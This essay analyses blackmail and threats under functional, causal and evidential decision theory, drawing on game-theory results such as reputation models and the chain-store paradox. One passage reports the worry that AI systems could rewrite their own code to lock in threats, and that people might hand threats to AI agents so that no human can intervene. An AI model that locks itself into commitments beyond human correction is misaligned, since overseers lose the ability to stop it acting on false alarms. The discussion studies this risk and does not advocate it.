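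*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* shows how hard it is to write such a rule without a loophole. The post originally argued that sensible agents can avoid ruinous conflicts between their commitments. A few days later, its author considered an exception in which you yield to an opponent who became a rock before learning that you make this exception. The exception seems harmless because an opponent who didn't know about it can't have been encouraged by it, but if enough agents adopt it, the winning strategy is to become a rock without checking whether that is beneficial. The author called this a "potentially fatal flaw".

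FDT recommends paying in more cases than the proposed rule, which tells a victim to refuse any blackmailer who became fixed because people yield. If the boss learned to blackmail from mayors who reason nothing like the current victim, the rule still tells her to refuse. FDT can recommend paying, because it treats him like a natural hazard that her way of deciding did nothing to create.

### Racing to commit

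Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when both sides understand the advantage of committing first. The post uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses by the expected consequences of its actions and doesn't care whether someone's bad behaviour created its options. Such an agent is a bully, because it will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and a coward, because it gives in to credible threats unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

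As with the mayor and the boss, being first means committing before learning what the other side has done. This makes it dangerous for an agent to think before it commits. If it reasons carefully about its opponent, it may work out that the opponent will never back down, and then give way. If it had committed before thinking the matter through, the opponent might have given way instead. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more before committing, but each does better by committing early, while it still knows little.

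Commitments made in ignorance can be very bad. Kokotajlo had a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks how badly things would have gone if she could have made any threat binding.

Commitments made with good intentions can still be dangerous. In another of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they define bullying by different formulas for a fair division. One uses the Nash solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose they have $100 to divide and the first system can use at most $50. The Nash solution gives each of them $50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first about $33 and the second about $67. Each regards the other's division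 as bullying, and they go to war.

Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a big problem, but he worries that AI systems could commit more firmly than people can by altering their own code. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people may have a reason to delegate their threats to AI agents, since a commitment may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene. Nobody could then stop the system from acting on a false alarm.

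*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't need to hurry to commit, because the deadline is the moment an agent looks at its opponent's commitment. An agent that avoids looking can think for as long as it likes. If neither side looks, each has to choose a demand compatible with one it hasn't seen, which favours moderate demands.

In the post's example, two sides each claim 51 per cent of a pie. Each has resolved to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent, plus half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47 per cent, because 49 − ½ × (51 − 47) = 47, which is 3 points less than they would get from an even split. When the claims overlap more, much more of the pie is destroyed. If each side claims 60 per cent and tolerates the other taking 40, the same rule leaves each with 20 per cent, and if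 each claims two thirds, the whole pie is destroyed.

An agent may find it difficult not to look, because considering what kind of opponent it is likely to meet already involves forming a picture of that opponent. The post eventually accepts that this picture might by accident be accurate enough for the opponent's threats to work.

In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky says that a rational agent shouldn't be afraid to learn things, because if it is updateless, it will respond to news in the way its earlier self would have wanted. An updateless mayor can watch the boss's film and still refuse, if refusing was the best policy before she saw it.

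The post agrees, but replies that the agent must still decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns about others. Letting an action depend on the opponent's commitment can avoid a disastrous conflict with someone who really won't back down, but it also gives opponents a reason to make such commitments. The right balance depends on which opponents the agent expected to meet, so agents with different expectations will choose different policies and may end up in conflict. The post also doubts that greater intelligence will solve this by itself, because it makes agents better both at coordinating and at finding ways to get a slightly larger share for themselves. Similarly, getting better at Go doesn't make it easier to beat an equally good copy of yourself.

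DiGiovanni takes a similar view in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. Updateless reasoning, or any other way of making commitments conditional, seems to prevent commitments that overlook basic contingencies. But agents still have an incentive to limit how far their decisions depend on each other's, so they can end up with incompatible demands. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

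Repeated dealings may make clashes less wasteful. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) analyses two players who divide a surplus in every period and can pay to commit themselves to a demand. They get nothing in any period when their commitments are incompatible, and each agreement becomes the starting point for the next negotiation. Pei shows that when commitment is nearly free, the game has equilibria in which patient players waste almost nothing. However, the players may not reach one of these equilibria, and the result doesn't cover a single threat between strangers, who have no earlier agreement to fall back on.

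### Yielding with a probability

Yudkowsky has proposed a way of responding to unfair demands that doesn't require knowing why the other side is fixed. It is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither player gets anything. Suppose the second player considers $5 each to be fair. If the proposer offers $4, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. He would keep $6 if she accepted, so he expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, and would have done better to offer $5. If he offers $1, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9.

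| Offer | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $4 | $6 | just under 5/6 (83%) | just under $5 | about $3.33 |
| $2 | $8 | just under 5/8 (63%) | just under $5 | about $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | just under 5/9 (56%) | just under $5 | about $0.56 |

Rejecting every offer below $5 would also make greed unprofitable, but she would then get nothing from any low offer. She could lose a lot this way if the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair. Under her actual policy, a proposer who sincerely believes he deserves $6 still gets a deal about five times in six. She uses the same probabilities whether he is greedy, mistaken or hypnotised, so he gains nothing by binding himself to offer $4.

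In a blackmail case, the fair outcome is that no threat comes, which is worth zero to the blackmailer. If the victim pays with probability p, the blackmailer expects to gain p × c and to lose (1 − p) × k. Threatening loses money on average whenever

p < k/(c + k).

Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider a victim who randomises in the mechanical blackmail problem, so the figures that follow are an original calculation from their payoffs. The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so blackmail is profitable on average only if the probability of payment is above about 99.9001 per cent.

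| Victim pays | Blackmailer's average per threat | Victim's average loss per threat |
|---|---|---|
| Always | +$1,000 | $1,000 |
| 99.9% of the time | −$1 | $1,999 |
| 99.8% of the time | −$1,002 | $2,998 |
| 99% of the time | −$9,010 | $10,990 |
| Never | −$1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

A victim who pays 99.8 per cent of the time therefore makes the threat unprofitable, with some margin. A fixed blackmailer will threaten her anyway, and each threat costs her about $2,998 on average. That is roughly three times the cost of always paying, but a three-hundredth of the cost of always refusing.

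This greatly improves her position when she doesn't know which kind of blackmailer she will meet. Suppose some share of the threats a payer would receive come from fixed blackmailers, and the rest come from blackmailers who know her policy and threaten only if they expect to profit. Her average loss per threat a payer would receive is then as follows.

| Share from fixed blackmailers | Always pay | Always refuse | Pay 99.8% of the time |
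|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | $100 | $0.30 |
| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $30 |
| 40% | $1,000 | $400,000 | $1,199 |

Paying 99.8 per cent of the time is better than always paying if the fixed share is below about 33 per cent, and better than always refusing if the share is above zero. FDT picks the best available policy, so if she can randomise, it will usually recommend randomising where it would otherwise have recommended paying.

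CDT and EDT still recommend always paying once the letter has arrived, so a victim who follows either theory would have to bind herself to the random draw beforehand. Even an FDT victim will sometimes find the draw hard to follow, because on average one draw in 500 requires her to refuse and lose $1,000,000 when she could have paid the blackmailer $1,000.

The calculation assumes that the blackmailer maximises expected money and can't foresee the draw. If she could foresee it, she would send the letter only when the draw was going to favour payment, which is 99.8 per cent of the time. The victim would then lose $998 on average, so randomising would save the victim $2. The mechanical blackmailer predicts her victim perfectly, so the method works against her only if perfect prediction means knowing the victim's probabilities but not the result of the draw.

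She also has to know those probabilities and believe that the victim will stick to them. A commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* objects that the idea assumes a lot of communication and reliable commitment, whereas players in the usual ultimatum experiment meet once, can't talk and know little about each other. Another likes the idea but is wary of applying it everywhere, and imagines rolling a twenty-sided die to decide whether to leave a partner over annoying snoring, because leaving for certain would destroy too much expected value.

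Finally, the victim needs a fair idea of what the blackmailer would lose by carrying out the threat. The mayor can't use the method effectively, because the boss loses only 1 by publishing and gains 20 from a payment. To make his threat unprofitable, she would have to pay less than one time in 21, and she would then lose about 96 on average to a relentless boss, hardly better than if she always refused. Misjudging the blackmailer's loss also matters in the mechanical blackmail. If publication cost the blackmailer $100,000 instead of $1,000,000, she would make about $798 per threat from someone who paid 99.8 per cent of the time. If it cost her nothing, she would profit from anyone who ever paid.

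## A blackmailer who acts against its own interest

Some blackmailers carry out threats they are free to drop, even though carrying them out costs k and brings in no money. A victim who refuses to pay one of them suffers the full damage D. But victims can rarely be sure they face such a blackmailer, and a rational blackmailer has good reason to pretend to be one.

### How likely the threat has to be

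Let p be the chance that the blackmailer will carry out the threat if the victim refuses. Paying costs the victim the demand, c, and refusing costs p × D on average, where D is the damage threatened. The victim therefore does better to pay when p is above c/D. If the demand is $10,000 and the damage $100,000, that threshold is 10 per cent. In the mechanical blackmail, where the demand is a thousandth of the damage, it is 0.1 per cent.

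In a March 1959 lecture on blackmail, Ellsberg described the blackmailer's task as making the threat plausible enough. Because the victim's estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective, he concluded that successful blackmail is an art that logic can't fully explain. A second lecture, sixteen days later, dealt with the political uses of madness. McManus (2019), in *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, summarises its argument that a leader who threatens a ruinous war is more likely to get his way if he is "convincingly mad".

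Ellsberg had two kinds of madness in mind. A blackmailer may be unpredictable, so that people consider him "at least 1% likely to do anything", or he may be consistent but have strange priorities, such as complete indifference to the costs of war. Game theorists would usually call the second kind rational because he pursues his goals efficiently, but the victim has the same reason to believe his threat.

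Paying a blackmailer who might do anything is worth less than paying one with strange priorities, because the first might still do the damage after the victim has paid, while the second stops once he has what he wants. McManus similarly argues that heads of government bargain best when opponents believe they have extreme preferences about one particular issue, as Hitler seemed to have about uniting German nationals during the Sudetenland crisis.

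Feigned madness has a poor record in diplomacy. McManus cites research finding that Nixon, Khrushchev and the North Korean leadership failed to persuade opponents that they were mad enough to carry out nuclear threats. Her own statistical work suggests that a reputation for madness rarely helps in a crisis and makes deterrence more likely to fail. In ordinary negotiations, however, psychologists have found that displays of anger and volatile moods can win concessions. Ellsberg told McManus that the theory was a warning about how America's adversaries might behave, not advice to American leaders.

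### The chain-store paradox

A blackmailer with several victims may carry out a costly threat against one to frighten the others into paying. This seems rational, but in 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that it is surprisingly hard to justify.

In Selten's example, a chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If one opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to scare off, so it will share the market. Everyone can work this out, so a price war in the second-last town can't influence the last competitor, and the store will share the market there too. The same argument applies to each earlier town. Competitors therefore open in all 20 towns and the store never fights, even though it would seem sensible to fight the first few and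 scare off the rest.

In the blackmail version, one blackmailer makes demands of several victims in turn, and each victim sees what happened to the earlier ones. Refusing corresponds to opening a shop, and carrying out the threat corresponds to starting a price war. By Selten's argument, every victim refuses and the blackmailer drops every threat. Milgrom and Roberts (1981), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out the strange implication that even a competitor who had watched the store fight every previous one would remain absolutely confident that the store was about to stop fighting.

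### How a small doubt supports the threat

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that the paradox disappears if victims are slightly unsure whom they are dealing with. Milgrom and Roberts found the same result independently. Game theorists model this uncertainty by letting a player be one of several "types". The other players assign a probability to each type and revise it as they watch what the player does.

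Here the blackmailer may be one of two types. The sane type cares only about money and loses k if it carries out a threat. The irrational type always carries out its threats. Kreps and Wilson give the irrational type unusual preferences, so that it enjoys the fight, while Milgrom and Roberts have it follow a fixed rule whatever the payoffs, with much the same results.

Suppose a blackmailer demands $10,000 and threatens damage of $100,000, and carrying out the threat would cost him $5,000. He writes to Amy, then to Ben, then to Cleo. Let m be the probability the current victim assigns to the blackmailer being irrational. To work out what Amy should do, we start with Cleo, the last victim.

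- Cleo is the last victim, so a sane blackmailer has nobody left to impress and will drop the threat if she refuses. Only the irrational type would harm her. She pays if m is above 0.1.
- Ben has to consider what a sane blackmailer would do to influence Cleo. If m is already above 0.1, harming Ben keeps Cleo willing to pay, so the blackmailer spends $5,000 to gain $10,000. If m is lower, he can't always harm Ben, because Cleo would then learn nothing from it and would refuse. Nor can he always spare Ben. In that case harming him would prove the blackmailer irrational, Cleo would certainly pay, and a sane blackmailer would want to do it after all. So he harms Ben occasionally, just often enough that Cleo, having seen it, puts m at exactly 0.1. For that to be right, the irrational type must account for one tenth of the cases in which Ben comes to harm. Ben's total risk is therefore 10 × m,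 and he pays if m is above 0.01.
- Amy's position is like Ben's, except that harming her only has to raise m to 0.01, the level at which Ben hesitates. The irrational type then accounts for one hundredth of the cases in which she comes to harm, so her total risk is 100 × m. She pays if m is above 0.001.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the blackmailer is irrational is therefore enough to bring Amy to the point of paying. She then runs a 10 per cent risk by refusing, of which 9.9 percentage points come from a sane blackmailer imitating an irrational one.

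The imitation has to be worth its cost. When harming one victim leaves the next exactly undecided about paying, the next victim pays the $10,000 half the time. The blackmailer therefore expects to receive $5,000, which just covers what it spent.

With n victims left, including the current one, the general rule is that the current victim pays if m is above (c/D)ⁿ.

| Victims left | c/D = 0.5 | c/D = 0.1 | c/D = 0.001 |
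|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% | 1 in a million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1 in a billion |
| 10 | about 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10³⁰ |

The blackmailer may never have to hurt anybody. If he has 20 victims and m is 0.002, the first 18 pay him a total of $180,000. He would certainly harm any of the first 17 who refused, because he would be spending $5,000 to protect larger payments still to come. Only the last two victims refuse, and he usually leaves them unharmed. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, too, price wars become very rare as the doubt about the store shrinks, but the fear of them can still keep competitors out.

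Victims may pay even if they all know that the blackmailer is sane. Selten's argument requires the blackmailer's sanity to be common knowledge, which means that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If Amy knows he is sane but thinks Ben might not know, she can expect the blackmailer to harm her if she refuses, in order to scare Ben into paying. Kreps and Wilson credit this variation to Milgrom.

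They also acknowledge how much the result depends on their choice of types. They suspect that the analysis of a long game could be made to give any result by choosing a suitable small doubt about a player's type, and they say that game theory can't help with that choice. The natural worry in a blackmail case, that the blackmailer may be someone who always carries out threats, is an assumption about people, and the rest of the analysis follows from it.

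Hwang (2024), in *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference*, gets a nearly opposite result without any irrational types. Two parties bargain repeatedly, and the one making demands doesn't know how weak the other is. Giving in once reveals weakness and invites worse demands, so the weaker party is reluctant to start, and brinkmanship usually fails. Setting a condition in advance and sticking to it can help, as when a union refuses to begin talks until the employer has ruled out wage cuts. A victim whose blackmailer keeps returning faces both problems, since he may carry out his threat if she refuses, but paying shows him that she will give in.

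### When each side may be irrational

A victim can also pretend to be irrational. Kreps and Wilson analyse a long contest between one store and one competitor, either of which may be a type that never gives way. If a party is rational, it pretends to be that type and hopes the other will give way first. The longer the fight lasts, the more likely each thinks it is that the other isn't pretending.

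The victim usually starts at a disadvantage. With the figures above and a 0.1 per cent chance that the blackmailer is irrational, Kreps and Wilson's formula for a continuous version of the contest makes the two sides evenly matched only if the blackmailer thinks the victim is about 68 per cent likely to be someone who never pays. She loses $90,000 more in each round she fights than she would by paying, hoping to save $10,000 a round later, while he spends $5,000 a round hoping to gain $10,000. A victim who expects only one demand in her life has no use for a reputation.

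Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, extend the idea to two people dividing a sum of money. An obstinate bargainer always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A sane one chooses an obstinate type to imitate, and then each waits for the other to concede. Suppose two bargainers each demand 60 per cent and discount the future at 10 per cent a month. One is 5 per cent likely to be obstinate and the other 1 per cent. By Abreu and Gul's formulas, the second gives in immediately four times out of five. Otherwise they may hold out for up to 15 months, and anyone who holds out longer is obstinate. A small difference in how likely two people seem to be obstinate can thus largely decide the outcome. If obstinacy becomes very rare on both sides and there are many types to imitate, the delay vanishes and the more patient bargainer gets the larger share.

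Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested this in the laboratory by adding obstinate types to a bargaining game. Their subjects imitated the obstinate types, broadly as the theory predicts.

### What each decision theory adds

A victim who follows CDT or EDT needs to know only how likely this blackmailer is to carry out this threat, given everything she has seen so far, and not whether the danger comes from a madman or an imitator. If m is 0.002, the chance that Amy's blackmailer will carry out the threat is 20 per cent. Refusing would cost her $20,000 on average, so she pays the $10,000.

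In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) recommends much the same approach to games in general. Each player should assign a subjective probability to every later move and then work backwards, as if solving a one-person decision problem. Kreps and Wilson object that such probabilities are ad hoc, though they concede that their own assumptions about what the players know are ad hoc too.

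Under FDT, Amy also considers why there are imitators. Suppose that she, Ben and Cleo all decide by the same procedure and that the blackmailer knows this. If the procedure's output is "refuse", no reputation will ever earn him anything, so a sane blackmailer drops his threats. Only an irrational one does harm, and with m at 0.002 each victim loses $200 on average. FDT therefore recommends refusing whenever m is below c/D, which is 10 per cent here, however many victims remain. Twenty CDT victims facing the same blackmailer in turn would lose about $182,000 between them, compared with $4,000 for twenty FDT victims. EDT victims can do as well as FDT victims if each treats her own refusal as strong evidence that the others will refuse and that the blackmailer expects it.

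A lone FDT victim among people who pay is in a worse position. If she is among the first 17 of the 20 victims, a sane blackmailer will harm her for refusing, to keep the others paying. FDT recommends that she refuse only if he would probably have foreseen her refusal and skipped her. He would have a reason to skip her, because making an example of her costs him $5,000 and skipping her costs nothing if the others don't notice. In Kreps and Wilson's model, he can't skip anyone.

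Refusing can be the better policy even when the blackmailer is really irrational. Suppose a vindictive man threatens only people he expects to pay, but will carry out his threat if they refuse. CDT recommends paying him because the threat is sincere. FDT recommends refusing, as it does with the mechanical blackmailer, because he doesn't threaten people he expects to refuse. FDT treats an irrational blackmailer like a flood only if he would threaten someone he knew would refuse, and then carry out the threat.

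Paying may also lead more people to act mad. If c/D is 0.1, the earlier reasoning about mixtures of fixed and responsive blackmailers implies that refusing is the better policy when paying would attract more than nine imitators for every truly irrational blackmailer. Past payments may even have contributed to true irrationality. McManus describes a model by Little and Zeitzoff in which preferences evolve over generations. In that model, people who would fight over a poor offer even when fighting is worse for them can prosper because others make them better offers. As with the crime families' custom of never backing down, that history matters to an FDT victim only if the people who made those offers decided in the same way as she does.

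### Whether carrying out a threat is irrational

All of this assumes that paying $5,000 to inflict a pointless harm is irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier once denied this. According to MacIntosh (2022), Gauthier's 1984 theory allowed an action to be rational even if it didn't advance the agent's aims, as long as forming the intention to do it advanced them by changing how other people behave. This covered promises to cooperate and threats to retaliate. In the example above, making the threat is profitable on average if more than one victim in three pays. In that case, Gauthier's theory could count it as rational to make the threat and, if the victim refuses, to carry it out. FDT can recommend the same to a blackmailer whose victims predict what he would do.

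In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) still held that it can be rational to keep a promise, but he dropped the claim that it can be rational to carry out a failed threat. A farmer who gets help today by promising to help with his neighbour's harvest next week is still better off after keeping his word than if they had made no deal, but a blackmailer who carries out a failed threat is worse off than if he had never made it. MacIntosh argues that neither version of Gauthier's theory succeeds, because both approve the same actions as the standard theory they were supposed to improve on.

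The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that Gauthier's original mistake lay elsewhere, and argued from the victim's side. In an example from his *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), you and Parfit live on a desert island and can read each other's dispositions. You become a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, and hope to make Parfit your slave by regularly threatening to explode a bomb. Parfit can stay free only by becoming a "threat-ignorer", who disregards threats whatever the consequences. Since you will be able to see the change, he can reasonably expect it to work.

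But you might still make the threat, perhaps in a careless moment. Gauthier's original view implies that Parfit should ignore it, since it was rational to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. Parfit would then die because of a disposition he acquired only to make his life better. Parfit accepts that it may be best to have such dispositions, and even that people can't fake them, but says this "would not show that it must be rational to act upon them". Critics of FDT make the same distinction when they say that refusing can be foolish even if it is good to be the kind of person who refuses.

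Gauthier's later test seems to support Parfit here, although Gauthier meant it for the person making the threat. A threat-ignorer who ignores a real bomb ends up worse off than if he had never become one. A defender of FDT would not find this decisive, because they would compare the two dispositions before anyone knew whether the careless moment would come.

Gauthier's original view has a further difficulty when both people on the island follow it. If each had good reason to acquire their disposition, it is rational for Parfit to ignore the threat and rational for you to explode the bomb. Both people then die over a demand that neither thinks is worth dying for, even though neither makes a mistake after the threat. On Parfit's view, at least one of them could still save both by acting against their disposition, and it would be rational to do so.

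## Whether a theory's silence about irrational opponents counts against it

Readers of Schwarz's review of FDT argued on an internet forum about whether his blackmail example was legitimate. One objected that nobody threatens a person known to refuse, so it is contradictory to suppose that a known refuser receives a threat. Another answered that people do stupid things all the time, and that a blackmailer might not know whom he is dealing with, might predict badly, or might not care that the threat will end badly for him too. A defender of FDT replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had described a formal scenario in which the decision to threaten depends entirely on what the victim would do, and had never been discussing real-world blackmail.

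That reply understates FDT's scope. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a blackmailer who makes mistakes, and FDT's defenders in the forum soon agreed that an FDT agent pays when the threat doesn't depend on its policy. Still, FDT sometimes gives no answer about an irrational blackmailer, and whether this is a fault depends on the reason. The problem may leave out a fact that any theory would need, the theory's supporters may have excluded such opponents from their claims, or the theory may be unfinished.

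### What the word "irrational" leaves out

To choose a policy against an irrational blackmailer, the victim needs to know how likely he is to threaten her if she would pay, how likely he is to threaten her if she would refuse, and how likely he is to harm her after a refusal. The table gives these chances for four invented blackmailers. Each demands $10,000, threatens $100,000 of damage, and acts against his own interest in some way.

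| Blackmailer | Threatens a payer | Threatens a refuser | Harms a refuser he has threatened | Payer's average loss | Refuser's average loss | FDT | CDT and EDT, after the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vindictive but shrewd | 100% | 2% | 100% | $10,000 | $2,000 | Refuse | Pay |
| Reckless, but usually backs down | 100% | 100% | 5% | $10,000 | $5,000 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Reckless and sincere | 100% | 100% | 100% | $10,000 | $100,000 | Pay | Pay |
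| Picks fights with refusers | 10% | 100% | 100% | $1,000 | $100,000 | Pay | Pay |

FDT gives an answer about each of these men only when the figures are supplied, but CDT and EDT also require the probability that he will carry out the threat. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all three theories start from the agent's model of the world, and the two writers compare only agents whose model is accurate. An agent who thinks it is playing checkers when it is playing chess will do badly under any theory, and its losses are little evidence of its skill at making decisions.

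But FDT needs more information than its rivals, because an FDT victim also has to know how the blackmailer's threats would vary with her policy. She has only one policy at a time, so she can't learn this from her own experience and has to look at how he treats other people. Suppose she knows that he is either the vindictive, shrewd blackmailer or the reckless, sincere one. If she puts the chance that he is reckless at 8 per cent, refusing costs her $9,840 on average, slightly less than paying. At 9 per cent, refusing costs $10,820 on average, so she should pay.

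Game theory has a similar gap. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so the equilibrium is little help against an opponent who departs from it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays rock, this strategy wins as often as it loses on average, while playing paper would win every round.

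The argument that a rational blackmailer would neither make nor carry out a costly threat has the same weakness. If he makes one anyway, the argument still implies that the victim should refuse, because it assumes that he will behave rationally from now on. But by the same argument, a rational blackmailer wouldn't have made the threat. If this leads her to put the chance that he will harm her above 10 per cent, she does better to pay. Models with irrational types address this problem by stipulating how likely each type is.

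In the exchange MIRI published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares's correspondent says that problems about predictors need more detail, and guesses that game theorists would then get the right answer. The correspondent suggests that FDT may be "an approach to clarifying ambiguous games". This is useful when it is unclear what a predictor's forecast depends on, but the victim can't use it to work out whether an angry opponent will back down.

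The victim may rely on a false belief. Suppose she is certain that the blackmailer predicts perfectly and that she would refuse, so she assigns probability zero to receiving a blackmail letter. If one arrives anyway, the usual rule for updating probabilities is undefined, and FDT doesn't specify what she should believe instead. She avoids this problem if she allowed from the start for a small chance that he was reckless. She will already have taken that chance into account when choosing her policy, so the letter gives her no new reason to change it.

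### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares claim FDT seems to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, provided the agent's beliefs are accurate. They accept that no theory can do best in every problem. For example, "alphabetical decision theory" tells an agent to choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It is a bad rule, but its followers will do well if a powerful predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else.

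A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* shows why beliefs have to be accurate. Suppose a liar convinces an agent that option A pays $10 and option B pays nothing, when the reverse is true. CDT, EDT and FDT all choose A and get nothing. "Bad Decision Theory", which does the opposite of whatever CDT recommends, chooses B and gets the $10.

The fairness condition excludes opponents who react to an agent's decision theory rather than its behaviour. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone set on punishing FDT agents who offers them only bad and worse options, while CDT agents get excellent ones. An engineer building an agent for that world would be wise not to use FDT. The commenter artifax replied that no decision theory can solve this problem, since an agent can change its choices but not the theory it started with, and that the problem therefore hardly counts against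 FDT.

Some of FDT's critics agree. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog imagines roving bands who beat up followers of FDT, and says that this wouldn't make the theory wrong, because acting rationally doesn't always benefit the agent. But the example also raises a problem for FDT's defenders. If a theory can be right even though its followers do worse, then their success elsewhere doesn't by itself show that it is right. Defenders have to explain why success in fair problems is the kind that matters.

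They also have to say which problems are fair, and a footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares shows why this is hard. They imagine someone who keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. This person looks only at behaviour, so the problem seems fair, yet the FDT agent is always punished and agents with other theories may not be. Yudkowsky and Soares think the FDT agent should be compared with a CDT agent facing someone who keeps a copy of a CDT agent, but they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent for another.

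A blackmailer could do the same thing by threatening everyone whose answer would match the copy's. An FDT victim can't avoid the threat, so she pays. The copy therefore pays too, and the blackmailer leaves alone only those who would refuse.

Most irrational blackmailers are much simpler than this. A blackmailer is unfair if he would treat two victims differently because they follow different theories, even though they would respond in the same way. None of the four men in the table would do that. They may act foolishly or cruelly, but they respond only to what the victim would do, if they respond to her at all. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't set these men aside as unfair, and they don't need to, because FDT gives an answer about each of them.

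A blackmailer with a grudge against FDT is an unfair test of the theory, and so is one who misunderstands it. Suppose a blackmailer wrongly concludes that followers of FDT always pay, so he threatens all of them and nobody else. He would do this whatever FDT recommended, so refusing wouldn't deter him, and FDT recommends paying. His belief is false in general but correct about his own threats. CDT agents do better only because he never threatens them.

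Requiring accurate beliefs leaves out more of what makes irrational opponents difficult. A victim who mistakes the reckless, sincere blackmailer for the vindictive, shrewd one will follow FDT's advice to refuse, and lose $100,000 instead of $10,000. The opposite mistake is cheaper, because the policy she adopts costs $10,000 on average instead of $2,000. A CDT victim pays both men, so she doesn't have to tell them apart. If the two kinds are equally common, FDT victims lose their whole advantage over CDT victims once they mistake about one reckless man in 11 for a shrewd one. FDT could still be the better theory for someone with accurate beliefs, but the risk of such mistakes is a reason for real victims to be careful about using it.

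### Which losses to count

Yudkowsky and Soares count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". Schwarz objects that this test is ambiguous. If an outcome depends on behaviour whenever the behaviour is evidence for it, EDT will often do best. If an outcome depends on behaviour only when the agent can now affect it, a CDT supporter will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on what is already in the box. The same supporter can say that a blackmail victim's losses depend partly on a threat she can no longer prevent. Schwarz can see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems, though not all, but he considers it peculiar and tailored to FDT.

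Schwarz also gives a case in which it is unclear where the dilemma ends. A man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he has a much worse life than a CDT agent would. Artifax answered that if every ancestor had used FDT and faced this choice, nobody could explain why the first of them had children. Schwarz replied that he had described a case with ordinary uncertainty, and that he couldn't see how FDT agents did better in it, even on average.

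The same question arises if a blackmailer threatens a woman because her father, who reasoned as she does, once paid him. FDT treats her decision and her father's as a single output, so it can recommend that she refuse because her father would then have refused too. Someone who thinks her dilemma began when she received the threat will not count her father's refusal as a benefit of her decision.

James's proposal to test decision theories like software would remove much of this vagueness. But even a complete description of the blackmailers doesn't determine which theory performs best. Suppose 100 vindictive, shrewd blackmailers and 100 reckless, sincere ones each consider blackmailing one target, and the targets know which kind they face. FDT targets refuse the first kind and pay the second, while CDT targets pay both.

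| | FDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Threats received | 102 | 200 |
| Total loss | $1.2 million | $2 million |
| Average loss per target | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| Average loss per threat received | about $11,800 | $10,000 |

FDT does better on average per target because it prevents 98 threats, but CDT does better on average per threat because it never turns a $10,000 loss into a $100,000 one. Both averages come from the same population and the same payments, so adding detail to the program won't settle which average to use.

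Yudkowsky and Soares reject one way of choosing between theories for a similar reason. CDT supporters say that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is "dominant", meaning better whatever the opaque box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every theory has its own version of dominance, because each imagines the alternatives differently. They prefer to compare how much utility the theories achieve in practice. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill makes the same objection to that standard. Supporters of each theory think that the acts it recommends have the most expected utility, so appealing to expected utility assumes the answer. He also finds that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between several measures, including how much utility an agent gets over its life, how much it gets on average if it faces one dilemma repeatedly, and how much it would get in other possible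 worlds.

Demski's more exact standard is the expected value of a policy before the agent observes anything. He would apply it to single-player games drawn as trees of choices and chance events. Such a tree cannot represent an unfair problem, because it has no place for the player's theory. It can include an irrational blackmailer as a chance event, once someone supplies the probabilities. The standard makes FDT's claim precise, but it measures losses per target, and CDT's supporters dispute that choice.

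### Supposing something impossible

FDT also has a gap that better information about the blackmailer wouldn't fill. If a victim's decision procedure in fact outputs "pay", the victim can consider refusing only by supposing that the procedure outputs "refuse", which is mathematically false.

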